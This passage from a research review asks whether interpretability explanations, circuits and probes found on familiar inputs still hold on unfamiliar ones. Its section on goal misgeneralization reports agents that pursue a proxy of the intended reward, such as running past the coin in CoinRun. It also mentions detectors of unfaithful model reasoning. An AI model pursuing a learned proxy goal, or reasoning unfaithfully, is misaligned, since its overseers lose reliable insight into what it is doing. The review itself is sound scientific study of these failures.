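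|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

About 63% of the transfers succeeded (172 of 272, counting each direction separately). About three quarters of the pairs come from the box task, so this figure mostly reflects that task. Scores could drop sharply. In one model, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on prompts about the first object but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. An explanation of "how the model remembers what is in a box" based on prompts about the first object would be mostly wrong for prompts about the eighth.

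A circuit can score well even when the model uses more than one mechanism. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task, which is worse than the baseline, and the box circuit scored only 0.12 on addition. But when Rai and colleagues looked for a single circuit on an equal mix of the two tasks, they found one that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. It was mostly the two circuits combined. Methods for finding circuits average each connection's importance over all the prompts, so their results don't show whether the prompts share one mechanism or use two separate ones. Rai and colleagues therefore first group prompts on which the same connections matter, then find a circuit for each group.

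Other tests have had better results, though the inputs changed less. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) studied a small language model whose developer switched its training data partway through from one collection of web pages to another. The five attention heads that the paper had identified as a circuit for repeated patterns kept that role after the switch. Both collections were general web text, and the paper warns that a switch to computer code or other languages might have changed the circuit. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) fitted a mathematical description of how a prompt changes a model's internal activity. In most layers, the description also worked for three paraphrases of the prompt.

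Feature attributions can get worse even when the system's answer is right. In *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) trained networks to recognise wild animals in photographs from automatic cameras, then tested them on photographs from a camera in a new place. They explained the answers with Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of a picture that contributed most to the answer. The average fidelity of these explanations fell from 0.778 on familiar cameras to 0.584 on new ones. Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted tree branches, even when the network had named the animal correctly.

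An explanation that highlights a branch may be correct, since the network may really have used the branch. The drop in fidelity is better evidence that the explanations got worse. Training methods meant to help networks cope with new places did not solve the problem. One of them reduced the drop, but its fidelity started at only 0.612 and ended at 0.520, below that of ordinary training.

Some of the difference between two tests can be random variation rather than an effect of the new inputs. *SIFT* (2026) examined detectors that judge whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Their average score fell from 0.76 to 0.58 on models they weren't trained on. The score is the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. But over 80% of the instability of one attribution-based detector was random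 variation that also appeared when the inputs stayed the same. Without repeating the original test, a researcher would have blamed the new inputs for most of that instability.

### A random network as a baseline

An explanation can also fail on new inputs because it never described anything the network had learned. Méloux and colleagues show how easily this happens with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some fact from a network's internal activity. They replaced the weights of the language model BERT with random numbers and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. A probe could still tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance.

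A probe can succeed on a random network because different words produce different patterns of activity, and the probe can learn which patterns go with praise. Its success therefore shows only that some information about the words is present, not that the network has learned to extract or use it.

The remedy is to run the same method on networks of the same design with random weights. A finding counts only if it is clearly stronger in the trained network than in the random ones. For probes, this test removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. Méloux and colleagues call this test a very low bar. A circuit for the first object in a list might easily pass, because a random network can't do the task at all. The same circuit might still fail on the eighth object.

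They trace the failures on new inputs to non-identifiability, which means that the data can't determine which explanation is right. In the loan system, for example, income and neighbourhood explained the familiar decisions equally well. In such cases, details of the method determine which explanation it gives.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from translation into Spanish, where a program has to choose a masculine or feminine form for "the doctor". If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that makes the program choose the masculine form might respond to men or to doctors, and only the second would suggest a bias. Testing the neuron on a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor might show which it responds to.

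### Predicting which rule a network has learned

Li and colleagues designed their 270 bracket networks around this kind of ambiguity. They used one type of bracket and strings of up to 40 symbols. Half of the training strings followed both the counting rule and the nesting rule, and the other half broke both. The unfamiliar test set contained 1,000 strings that followed only the counting rule, so a network that accepted all of them was counting, and one that rejected all of them was checking the nesting.

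The networks had one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. The researchers also varied weight decay, a setting that keeps shrinking the weights during training so that only useful ones stay large. For each of the 18 combinations of settings, they trained 15 networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Of the 270 networks, 66 accepted every test string, and 61 of these had only one layer. Another 28 rejected at least 90% of the test strings, and all of them had two or three layers. The other 176 fell in between.

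The question was whether anyone could have predicted this without using the test strings. In a properly nested string read from left to right, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. In "())(", they do so at the third symbol, so that position is a violation. Li and colleagues looked at how much attention each head gave each position when the network had reached the end of a string. They picked out heads that gave every violation more attention than every other position, or gave every violation less. A head had to do this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

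Networks with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on the test strings. The number of layers and the weight decay also affected which rule a network learned, but the heads helped predict the rule even among networks with the same settings. Li and colleagues compared such networks for every combination of settings that had more than one layer and produced widely varying behaviour. In these comparisons, the typical network without such a head followed the nesting rule no better than the worst quarter of those with one.

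The heads were less consistent. Of those that tracked nesting on familiar strings, 23% did not do so on the test strings. A description of these heads based on the familiar strings would have been wrong on the test strings.

To test whether the heads were responsible for the nesting rule, the researchers made every head in a network spread its attention evenly over all positions. In networks where a head always attended more to violations on the test strings, this usually weakened the nesting rule, as expected if the attention patterns supported it. "Sign-matching" heads instead attended to violations if the string ended on one, and to the other positions if it didn't. Networks with these heads on the test strings usually followed the nesting rule better after the change, so the heads seemed to hinder the rule even though their presence reliably predicted it.

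This result depends on how the heads are classified. When the researchers classified them by their behaviour on familiar strings, removing the attention patterns tended to weaken the nesting rule in networks with either kind of head. They also changed all the heads at once, so other heads may have caused some of the effect. Changing one head at a time gave the same pattern, but more weakly.

Removing all the attention patterns reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only about 0.5% on average, so a researcher who had tested only those strings might have concluded that the patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks have backup mechanisms that work on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones.

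They repeated the study with 79 networks trained to turn English statements into questions. To turn "the dog that can swim will bark" into a question, a speaker moves the main verb's auxiliary, "will", to the front, not the first auxiliary, "can". The training sentences fit both rules. An attention pattern on familiar sentences again predicted which rule a network would follow on sentences where the two rules gave different questions. Removing the pattern did not change which rule the network followed.

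### A leftover rule

About a dozen of the bracket networks followed neither rule on the test strings. They accepted strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected those that began with a closing one, which made up about 55% of the test strings.

The networks can't have been relying on this rule for familiar strings. The rule accepts every correct familiar string, since they all begin with an opening bracket, but it also accepts about half of the incorrect ones. A network using only this rule would be right about 75% of the time, but these networks scored at least 99%.

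Li and colleagues think the rule is left over from early in training, when it would have been a quick way to get many answers right. As the network learned better rules, it also learned to suppress this one, but only on the kind of string it was trained on. They call the mechanism behind such a rule a vestigial circuit. As evidence, they note that the rule survived only in one-layer networks trained without weight decay, which tends to remove weights that are no longer useful. Many other one-layer networks also seemed to use the rule on the test strings for a time and then stop.

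The researchers could check this on individual strings only at the few points in training where they had saved a copy of the network. They also didn't isolate the circuit, so the account is a well-supported guess. The example still shows why studying familiar inputs can be insufficient, even in a very small network. The rule determined every answer on the test strings, but nothing in the network's behaviour on familiar inputs revealed it.

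### Predicting right and wrong answers from a mechanism

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger network, the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3. They wanted to use mechanisms that researchers had already found on familiar prompts to predict whether each of the model's answers was right.

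In one of their tasks, the model has to name the country a city is in. On familiar prompts, it reads the city's name, represents the country in its middle layers, and then outputs the country. The researchers find the pattern of activity that represents the country by copying activity between runs, as in the Rome and Paris example.

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, uses the same kind of copying to check a new answer:

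1. Run the model on the new prompt and record its answer and the country pattern.
2. Copy the pattern into several runs on familiar prompts that the model answered correctly.
3. See how strongly those runs now give the same answer as the new prompt.

If the other runs give the same answer as the model gave on the new prompt, the model probably reached it in the usual way, and the method predicts that it is right. Suppose the new prompt first lists two cities in Suriname, then asks about Kyoto, and the model answers "Suriname". If the country pattern still represents Japan, the other runs would answer "Japan", and the mismatch would suggest that something else in the prompt produced "Suriname". The method is less suited to catching errors that go through the usual mechanism, as when the model has learned the wrong country for a city.

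Their other method, value probing, needs no copying once researchers have located the pattern. They train a classifier on prompts that the model answered correctly, so that it learns to recognise which country the pattern represents. If the classifier can't confidently match the pattern from a new prompt to any country, the method predicts that the model will answer that prompt incorrectly.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two common ones. The first uses the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to the words of its answer. The second is an ordinary probe, trained on right and wrong answers, that reads the activity at the end of the prompt without regard to its role. They used five tasks, each with two kinds of unfamiliar prompt, and the table shows one kind per task. The scores are again probabilities of ranking a right answer above a wrong one, and those for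 confidence come from the best of four versions.

| Task and change to the prompt | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? (new currency) | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 | 0.777 |
| Who receives the gift? (Chinese names) | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 | 0.611 |
| Which country is a city in? (examples all from Suriname) | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 | 0.652 |
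| Exam questions (a misleading extra option) | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 | 0.774 |
| Refusing to discuss Harry Potter (new wording) | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 | 0.649 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten kinds of unfamiliar prompt. On familiar prompts, the ordinary probe beat it on three of the five tasks, and scored 0.955 on prices and 0.940 on Harry Potter. Anyone choosing a method by its score on familiar prompts would have picked the probe for these tasks, but its scores fell to 0.627 and 0.648 on unfamiliar ones. Value probing was less reliable than counterfactual simulation and often did no better than confidence.

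The advantage of counterfactual simulation over confidence grew as the prompts became harder. When all the example cities were in Vietnam, the model's accuracy barely changed, and both methods scored about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy dropped from 90% to 72% and the best confidence score fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

The method depends on researchers having already found the right mechanism. On the gift task, where they know the mechanism well, its predictions were nearly perfect. On the exam questions, they know only how the model selects one of the lettered options, not how it solves problems in law or algebra, and the method did only slightly better than confidence. Huang and colleagues also chose changes that left the task the same, so their results don't show what would happen on an input that needs a different mechanism, such as a question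 about a city that has belonged to two countries. The method also predicts only whether an answer is wrong, not what the answer will be.

### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

Researchers usually choose their own tasks and test sets, which makes results hard to compare. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 public competition with a common test based on problems from mathematical olympiads. Each entry receives a problem, a model that solves it correctly, and a type of change to the problem. The entry must predict whether the model would still succeed on changed versions or get most of them wrong.

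For example, a problem might give the lengths of a triangle's sides and ask for the length of a segment inside it. The organisers write a short program that solves the problem for any suitable lengths, so they can produce many new versions with known answers. They can then run the model on these versions and label it robust or not robust on that problem. They leave out unclear cases, such as problems the model solves only some of the time.

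The organisers planned at least eight models and 180 problems, 30 of them kept secret for the final test. This gives about 1,200 examples for training and 240 for testing. The main measure is accuracy, the share of cases an entry labels correctly.

In early trials on one 8-billion-parameter model, a baseline that probed the model's internal activity was right 58% of the time, and one based on its confidence while reasoning was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results varied between runs by about 8 and 10 percentage points respectively, so it is uncertain which method is better. Huang and colleagues' method used a known mechanism, but neither of these does, because nobody has worked out how these models solve olympiad problems.

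The AIMO Interpretability Challenge website lists 25 October 2026 as the deadline for entries and 11 December as the date of the final workshop. The organisers do not appear to have published results by early December. A high score would show that a method can tell reliable solutions from lucky ones on hard problems, but the method might do so by finding a pattern that correlates with robustness, without explaining how the model solves the problems.

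### Correlational and causal evidence

The bracket networks and the Llama experiments seem to support opposite conclusions. Li and colleagues argue that a pattern can help predict a behaviour without causing it. Huang and colleagues conclude that the features with a causal role are the ones that keep working on unfamiliar inputs.

However, Li and colleagues predicted which rule each of many networks had learned, while Huang and colleagues predicted which of one network's answers were right. A pattern can help identify a network's rule because it tends to develop along with that rule, even if it plays no part in applying it. Whether a single network's answer is right depends on whether the network used its normal mechanism for that answer, and features outside that mechanism give little indication of this. In Llama, probes of such features mostly scored below counterfactual simulation on unfamiliar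 prompts.

Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetics, where red hair has been linked to a different tolerance of painkillers. A doctor can use this link to predict a patient's reaction, but dyeing the patient's hair won't change that reaction. Similarly, looking for the nesting heads can help someone decide which of 270 networks to trust, but they can't assume that strengthening those heads will make a network follow the nesting rule. In some networks, it might make the network follow the rule less.

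A correlation found in one group of networks also may not hold in another. Li and colleagues could check the link between heads and rules because they had 270 networks, all trained in similar ways. Nobody has that many versions of a leading language model, and a model with a different design might develop the same heads for another reason.

*Position* sets out what each kind of evidence can support, using a three-step scale from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Suppose certain activity inside a chatbot tends to occur when it refuses harmful requests. Observing this shows that researchers can use the activity to predict refusals. If they change the activity and the chatbot refuses more often, that shows the activity affects refusals, at least on the prompts tested. To say that the chatbot would have refused a particular harmful request if the activity had been different, they need evidence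 about that request. None of these results alone shows that the finding will hold for a new kind of attack.

Causal evidence therefore doesn't guarantee that an explanation will predict behavior on unfamiliar inputs either. Li and colleagues' interventions had almost no effect on familiar strings but large effects on unfamiliar ones. Huang and colleagues found some patterns in early layers that strongly affected Llama's answers but predicted its errors poorly, probably because the model computes these patterns correctly even when it goes on to answer wrongly.

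The two approaches can also work together. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gurnee and others studied a model's attention patterns, predicted what kind of input would mislead it, and built a "visual illusion" that confirmed their causal account. A correct prediction like this is less likely to be an accident than a good average score on familiar inputs, because a wrong account of the mechanism would usually lead to the wrong illusion.

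## Why networks respond as they do to unfamiliar inputs

A network's design and training make some responses to unfamiliar inputs more likely than others, so researchers can partly predict how it will respond without knowing its particular mechanisms. Several theories describe which responses are likely, but each holds only under certain conditions. Two of the best known seem to contradict each other, since one predicts that outputs grow without limit as inputs become less familiar, while the other predicts that they converge to a fixed guess.

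### Straight lines beyond the data

Many networks apply a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Such a network can't produce a true curve, only straight segments joined at bends. Here is a tiny one with two units:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + 2 × ReLU(x − 1)

It matches x² exactly at 0, 1 and 2.

| x | x² | f(x) |
|---|---|---|
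| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 25 | 13 |
| 10 | 100 | 28 |

Between 0 and 2, f differs from x² by at most 0.25. But above 1 both units are active, and the output rises by 3 each time x rises by 1, however large x gets. Below 0 neither unit is active, so f is 0 at −10, where x² is again 100. More units would improve the fit between 0 and 2, but without examples beyond 2, training cannot determine where to put bends there.

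Along any direction away from the origin, a ReLU network's output eventually follows a straight line, because it consists of a limited number of straight segments. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved a stronger result for trained two-layer networks. As an input moves away from the origin in any direction, the slope of the output approaches a constant, and the gap between the slope and that constant shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the distance. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained in infinitely small steps. In tests on ordinary networks of various sizes, the outputs became almost perfectly straight as soon as the inputs left the training range.

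When the right answer also follows a straight line, such a network can extrapolate correctly, but only if the training examples cover every direction. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant in training, or allowed only negative values for some inputs, errors outside the training range were much larger. They connect this to misleading correlations in data. If camels appear only in deserts, for example, the training set has no examples in the direction of "camel without desert".

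Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, tested what happens when networks use other functions in place of ReLU. They trained networks to compute x² between −3 and 3. One network used sigmoids, S-shaped functions that level off at both ends. Outside the training range, its output kept rising past 9, the correct value at the edge, and levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The levelling off happened well outside the training range, which limits the result in *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) that sigmoid networks approach a constant near the border of that range.

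They also tested GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that is common in language models. A single GELU unit rises on one side and is nearly flat on the other, but the network grew on both sides because some of its units rose to the left and others to the right. At x = 200 it gave about 1,100 instead of 40,000. Of 15 networks that Rocha and colleagues trained with different sizes and random starts, 14 grew on both sides.

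A better choice of inputs can help a network extrapolate. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) describes a network that learned sin(x) between −π and π and failed outside that range. An identical network that received sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs had an error below 1%. With these inputs, every new x corresponds to a point on a circle that the training data already covered. The method works only if someone knows in advance that the pattern repeats.

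Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model generalises outside its training distribution only when its form matches the process that produced the data. This condition is too strict if an approximate answer is enough. Their GELU network stayed fairly close to x² up to x = 6, twice as far as its training range. *Into the danger zone* (2026), a paper on scientific uses of neural networks, notes that trained networks often extrapolate much further than pessimistic theories imply, and asks which properties of the problem make this possible.

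Straight-line growth makes a classifier falsely confident. The classifier calculates a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. If the scores for "cat" and "dog" rise along straight lines with slopes 3 and 2, the gap between them widens by 1 with every step. Once the gap reaches 10, the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 99.995%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that, under a very mild condition, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes a ReLU classifier nearly certain of some class. They note that the theorem doesn't directly apply to photographs, because a pixel has a maximum brightness.

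### Returning to a default answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern in networks whose inputs contain many values, such as the thousands of pixels in an image. As inputs became less familiar, the outputs often moved towards one fixed answer, close to the best answer a network could give without using the input.

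For example, suppose 70% of the training scans show healthy tissue and 30% show disease. If a classifier has to give every scan the same probability q of being healthy, its average penalty under the usual training rule is

−0.7 × ln(q) − 0.3 × ln(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.7. The theory therefore predicts that on increasingly strange scans, the classifier's probabilities will drift towards 0.7 and 0.3. For a network that predicts a number and is penalised by the square of its error, the default is the average of the training answers.

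Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews. The unfamiliar inputs included blurred faces, sketches of objects and pictures of skin from patients in another country. To measure how unfamiliar a set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the classifier did this, the closer the network's outputs generally were to the default. The evidence from reviews is weaker because, of the unfamiliar reviews, the researchers kept only those the model had misclassified, and a model may well be less certain about those.

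The researchers also looked for the cause. Training adjusts the weights to respond to a fairly small number of patterns that familiar inputs share. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so each later layer passes on less activity. The output then depends mostly on the biases, which are constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When the researchers calculated what the last layers would produce from no activity, the result was close to the default answer.

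Later work supports part of this account. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports that a network trained on small pictures of animals and vehicles had weaker internal activity when shown house numbers. But a network can lose the information that would mark an input as foreign. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* that this happens when all the training data are of one type, such as medical images, because the network learns only what separates the classes and discards whatever the images have in common. In one test with handwritten digits, a detector set to accept 95% of familiar inputs also accepted 53% of foreign ones. When a network has lost this information, there is less reason to expect its activity to shrink on foreign inputs.

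Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. When they altered handwritten digits to mislead the network, its activity grew and its outputs moved away from the default. In a network that estimated people's ages, outputs moved towards the default for blurred faces, but away from it, towards older ages, for faces with speckled noise. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore strongly activate a familiar feature by accident, and an explanation then has to identify that feature.

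Developers can use the default by choosing what the network predicts. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each option in a ten-class image classification problem, with 1 point for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Guessing any class without looking at the picture has an expected reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so declining is best. As the pictures became less familiar, this network declined more often, while an ordinary classifier almost never did.

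### What language models say when they don't know

Language models have a similar default, but it depends on how they are fine-tuned. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of example questions and answers, some of which concern facts the model never learned. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the model learns a blind guess for these questions, and that it later gives the same kind of answer to other questions it can't answer.

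They tested this on Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights, using multiple-choice questions. In one version of the fine-tuning data, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, they were split evenly between B and C. On new questions about which the models knew little, the model fine-tuned on the first version spread its probability over all four letters, while the model fine-tuned on the second moved towards B and C.

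In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned models to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar trivia questions, and the models also gave that answer to new unfamiliar questions. When the researchers instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to random questions, the model still used the phrase, but no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. Which training questions had that answer therefore mattered more than how many did.

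The default also changed when the researchers fine-tuned with rewards. They gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options averaged 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points. When declining also scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, and when declining scored 0, it declined. A chatbot that invents the biography of an obscure person may therefore do so partly because its fine-tuning examples included confident answers about people it had never read about.

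### When outputs grow and when they settle

The same network could show straight-line growth on some unfamiliar inputs and a return to a default on others. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues moved inputs further from the origin, while Kang and colleagues mostly rotated, blurred or replaced pictures, with pixel values staying in the usual range. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every number in the input doubles the activity in every layer, so the output grows. Rotating a digit leaves about the same amount of ink but changes the pattern, so later layers may respond less.

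A network's response to unfamiliar inputs also depends on its design. Many networks, including most language models, use layer normalisation, which rescales the activity in a layer to a standard size. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied its effect on infinitely wide networks. Without it, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. With a single normalised layer anywhere in the network, the expected output stays within a fixed bound for every input.

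Ziomek and colleagues also tested ordinary networks, including some that predicted a property of proteins from their chemistry. They trained these on proteins with a small surface area and tested them on larger ones, scoring them on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Networks with normalisation scored about 0.50 on the large proteins, against 0.31 for those without. On small proteins, all the networks scored between 0.58 and 0.60, so ordinary testing would barely have shown the difference. Bounded predictions aren't always better, though, because they level off even when the right answer keeps rising in a straight line.

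Normalisation can't fully explain the return to a default, because Kang and colleagues saw activity shrink in similar ways in networks with and without it. Ziomek and colleagues suggest that the number of values in each input also matters. For outputs to explode, the training set must contain examples that point in broadly similar directions, which is unlikely when each example consists of thousands of numbers.

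Rocha and colleagues consider a return to the default more dangerous in some respects, because people are less likely to question a plausible answer than an absurd one. A default answer can also mislead someone looking for an explanation. If a diagnostic network gives an unfamiliar scan a 30% chance of disease, a feature attribution might highlight a spot on the scan, even though the network would have given almost any strange picture the same answer.

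### Several rules that fit the same data

Two networks with the same design and training data can still respond differently to the same unfamiliar input. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. The procedure that trained the bracket networks is an example, since some learned to count and others learned to check nesting. Which model a procedure produces may depend on the random seed, a number that determines such things as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

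D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from faults that the data make almost unavoidable. Doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before photographing it, so a network that relies on ink will be more accurate on such photographs. Every well-trained network should learn this shortcut, a rule that works on the training data but isn't the one the developers wanted. With underspecification, retrained networks have different faults, and some may have learned the intended rule. An investigator with the resources might therefore retrain a failing system with several new seeds. If the failure persists, the data or the design is the more likely cause.

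Networks that differ only in their random seed can perform very differently on unfamiliar inputs, even when they score almost the same on ordinary tests. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six such versions of a speech-recognition model. Their word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on new recordings from the familiar collection, but differed by up to 8.57 points on a different collection. All six versions had the same starting weights, so the differences came from the order of the examples and other random details of training.

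Language models trained from scratch are more alike on average. *PolyPythias* (2025) finds that most of fifty training runs of small models went very similarly, with a few outliers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how closely models with different seeds agreed on the probability of each next word. Larger models came closer to agreeing as training went on, but all models agreed faster and more reliably on common words than on rare ones. An explanation of one model's ordinary behaviour may therefore hold for a retrained copy, even if the two differ on rare inputs.

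### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The agent may learn to pursue something that only coincided with the reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game with a coin at the right-hand end of every level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

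It may not be possible to tell from the score alone whether an agent is trying to get the coin. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59% of levels with randomly placed coins, while a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The trained agent might have done slightly better only because it was good at staying alive.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains how an agent can learn the wrong goal, using the same arithmetic that lets an explanation ignore rare inputs. Suppose the total reward in each level is between 0 and 1, and the right and wrong goals call for different actions in a share α of the training levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal loses no reward in the other levels, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. If training stops once the agent's average reward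 is within ε of the best, and α ≤ ε, the agent may still have the wrong goal.

The theorem shows only that this can happen. In experiments with three maze games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal in two of them until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the third, about 1% was enough. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. There seems to be no single threshold for all games.

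Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a remedy similar to fitting a surrogate to the worst case. A second program chooses levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward, so levels that expose the wrong goal come up more often. In a game where a mouse looks for cheese, every version of this method worked when only 1% of the original levels distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. In a harder game with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of the best possible reward was inaccurate.

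### One agent in 512

Even if researchers correctly identify the wrong goal an agent has learned, that goal may be specific to the agents they happened to train. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it seemed to prefer colour to shape.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) repeated the experiment on more than 1,000 agents, using a simpler maze. Most agents also chose the yellow gem over a red line. But when the line was green, many chose the line, as if they preferred shape.

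A screen makes yellow by combining red and green light, so an agent can recognise a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. An agent that relies on green may follow a green line, while one that relies on red may choose the yellow gem over the green line. On a plain black background, an agent's preference between green and red lines accounted for about 56% of the variation in how often agents chose the gem over a red line. The channel was therefore an important cause, but not the only one. One agent, for example, preferred a green line to a red line but also preferred a red line to a yellow gem.

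Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the seed, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, though it still navigated the maze competently. If about one training run in 512 produces such an agent, a researcher who trains ten has a 98% chance of not seeing one. This estimate is rough because Ramanauskas and Şimşek searched many measurements for anything unusual and were likely to find something. But they tested each agent on 1,000 levels per pair, so the odd preference was not measurement noise.

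This is a different kind of rarity from a failure on one input in 500. Few agents have the behaviour, but an agent that has it would show it whenever someone offered it that choice. A company that uses one trained model everywhere would therefore see the behaviour either regularly or not at all.

### Memorised exceptions

A network may also treat some inputs differently because it has memorised particular training examples. Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that memorisation can be necessary for accuracy when data contain many rare kinds of input. Suppose a training set has 10,000 photographs, and 1,000 rare kinds of photograph each make up one in 10,000 of all photographs. On average, about 368 of these kinds will appear exactly once in training, and those 368 together make up about 3.7% of future photographs.

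If a network treated every example that appeared only once as noise, it would have little basis for classifying that 3.7%. If it memorises those examples, it can classify similar pictures correctly. It will also memorise mislabelled pictures, because a single example isn't enough to distinguish a correctly labelled picture of a rare kind from a labelling mistake. The argument depends on the data having such a long tail and on the rare kinds not following from a general rule. If a rule covers them, the network doesn't need to memorise them.

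Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the idea in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). They trained thousands of image classifiers on different random parts of a dataset and compared those that had seen a given picture with those that hadn't. If 95% of the classifiers that had seen the picture label it correctly but only 20% of the others do, the network has to memorise the picture to get it right. Classifiers trained without the strongly memorised pictures were less accurate on new pictures, as the theory predicts.

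This complicates the earlier example of a medical condition that appears once in a dataset. A small model may ignore the record, but a large one may memorise it and diagnose the next similar patient correctly. Cen and Raghavan note that adding one example to the training data can change a model's predictions completely.

Each memorised case may have a short explanation, that the input resembles a particular training example, even though no short rule can describe a list of unrelated cases. Researchers can test this by retraining the network without that example. If the explanation is right, the unusual answer should disappear, whereas changing only the seed should usually leave it in place.

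### Features that interfere

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a network answer wrongly. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Superposition, the idea that networks use the same neurons for several features, could explain why such small changes work. Suppose a network detects stop signs by measuring one pattern of activity, and 100 other features each overlap with that pattern by a tenth. Any one of them at full strength changes the measurement by only 0.1. An attacker who increases all 100 by a tenth of their full strength changes it by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as much as a real stop sign would.

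On this account, interference does little harm on normal inputs because few features are active at once and their effects rarely add up. An unusual combination of features could cause the same error by chance, though that would be much less likely than when an attacker searches for the worst combination.

The best evidence that superposition makes networks easier to mislead comes from small artificial networks. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic found that networks became easier to mislead as they packed more features into the same number of neurons. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition in small networks changed how easily attacks succeeded, and that training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition. In a larger image classifier,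 they tested only how training against attacks affected superposition. The result fits the theory, but it doesn't show that reducing superposition would protect such a classifier.

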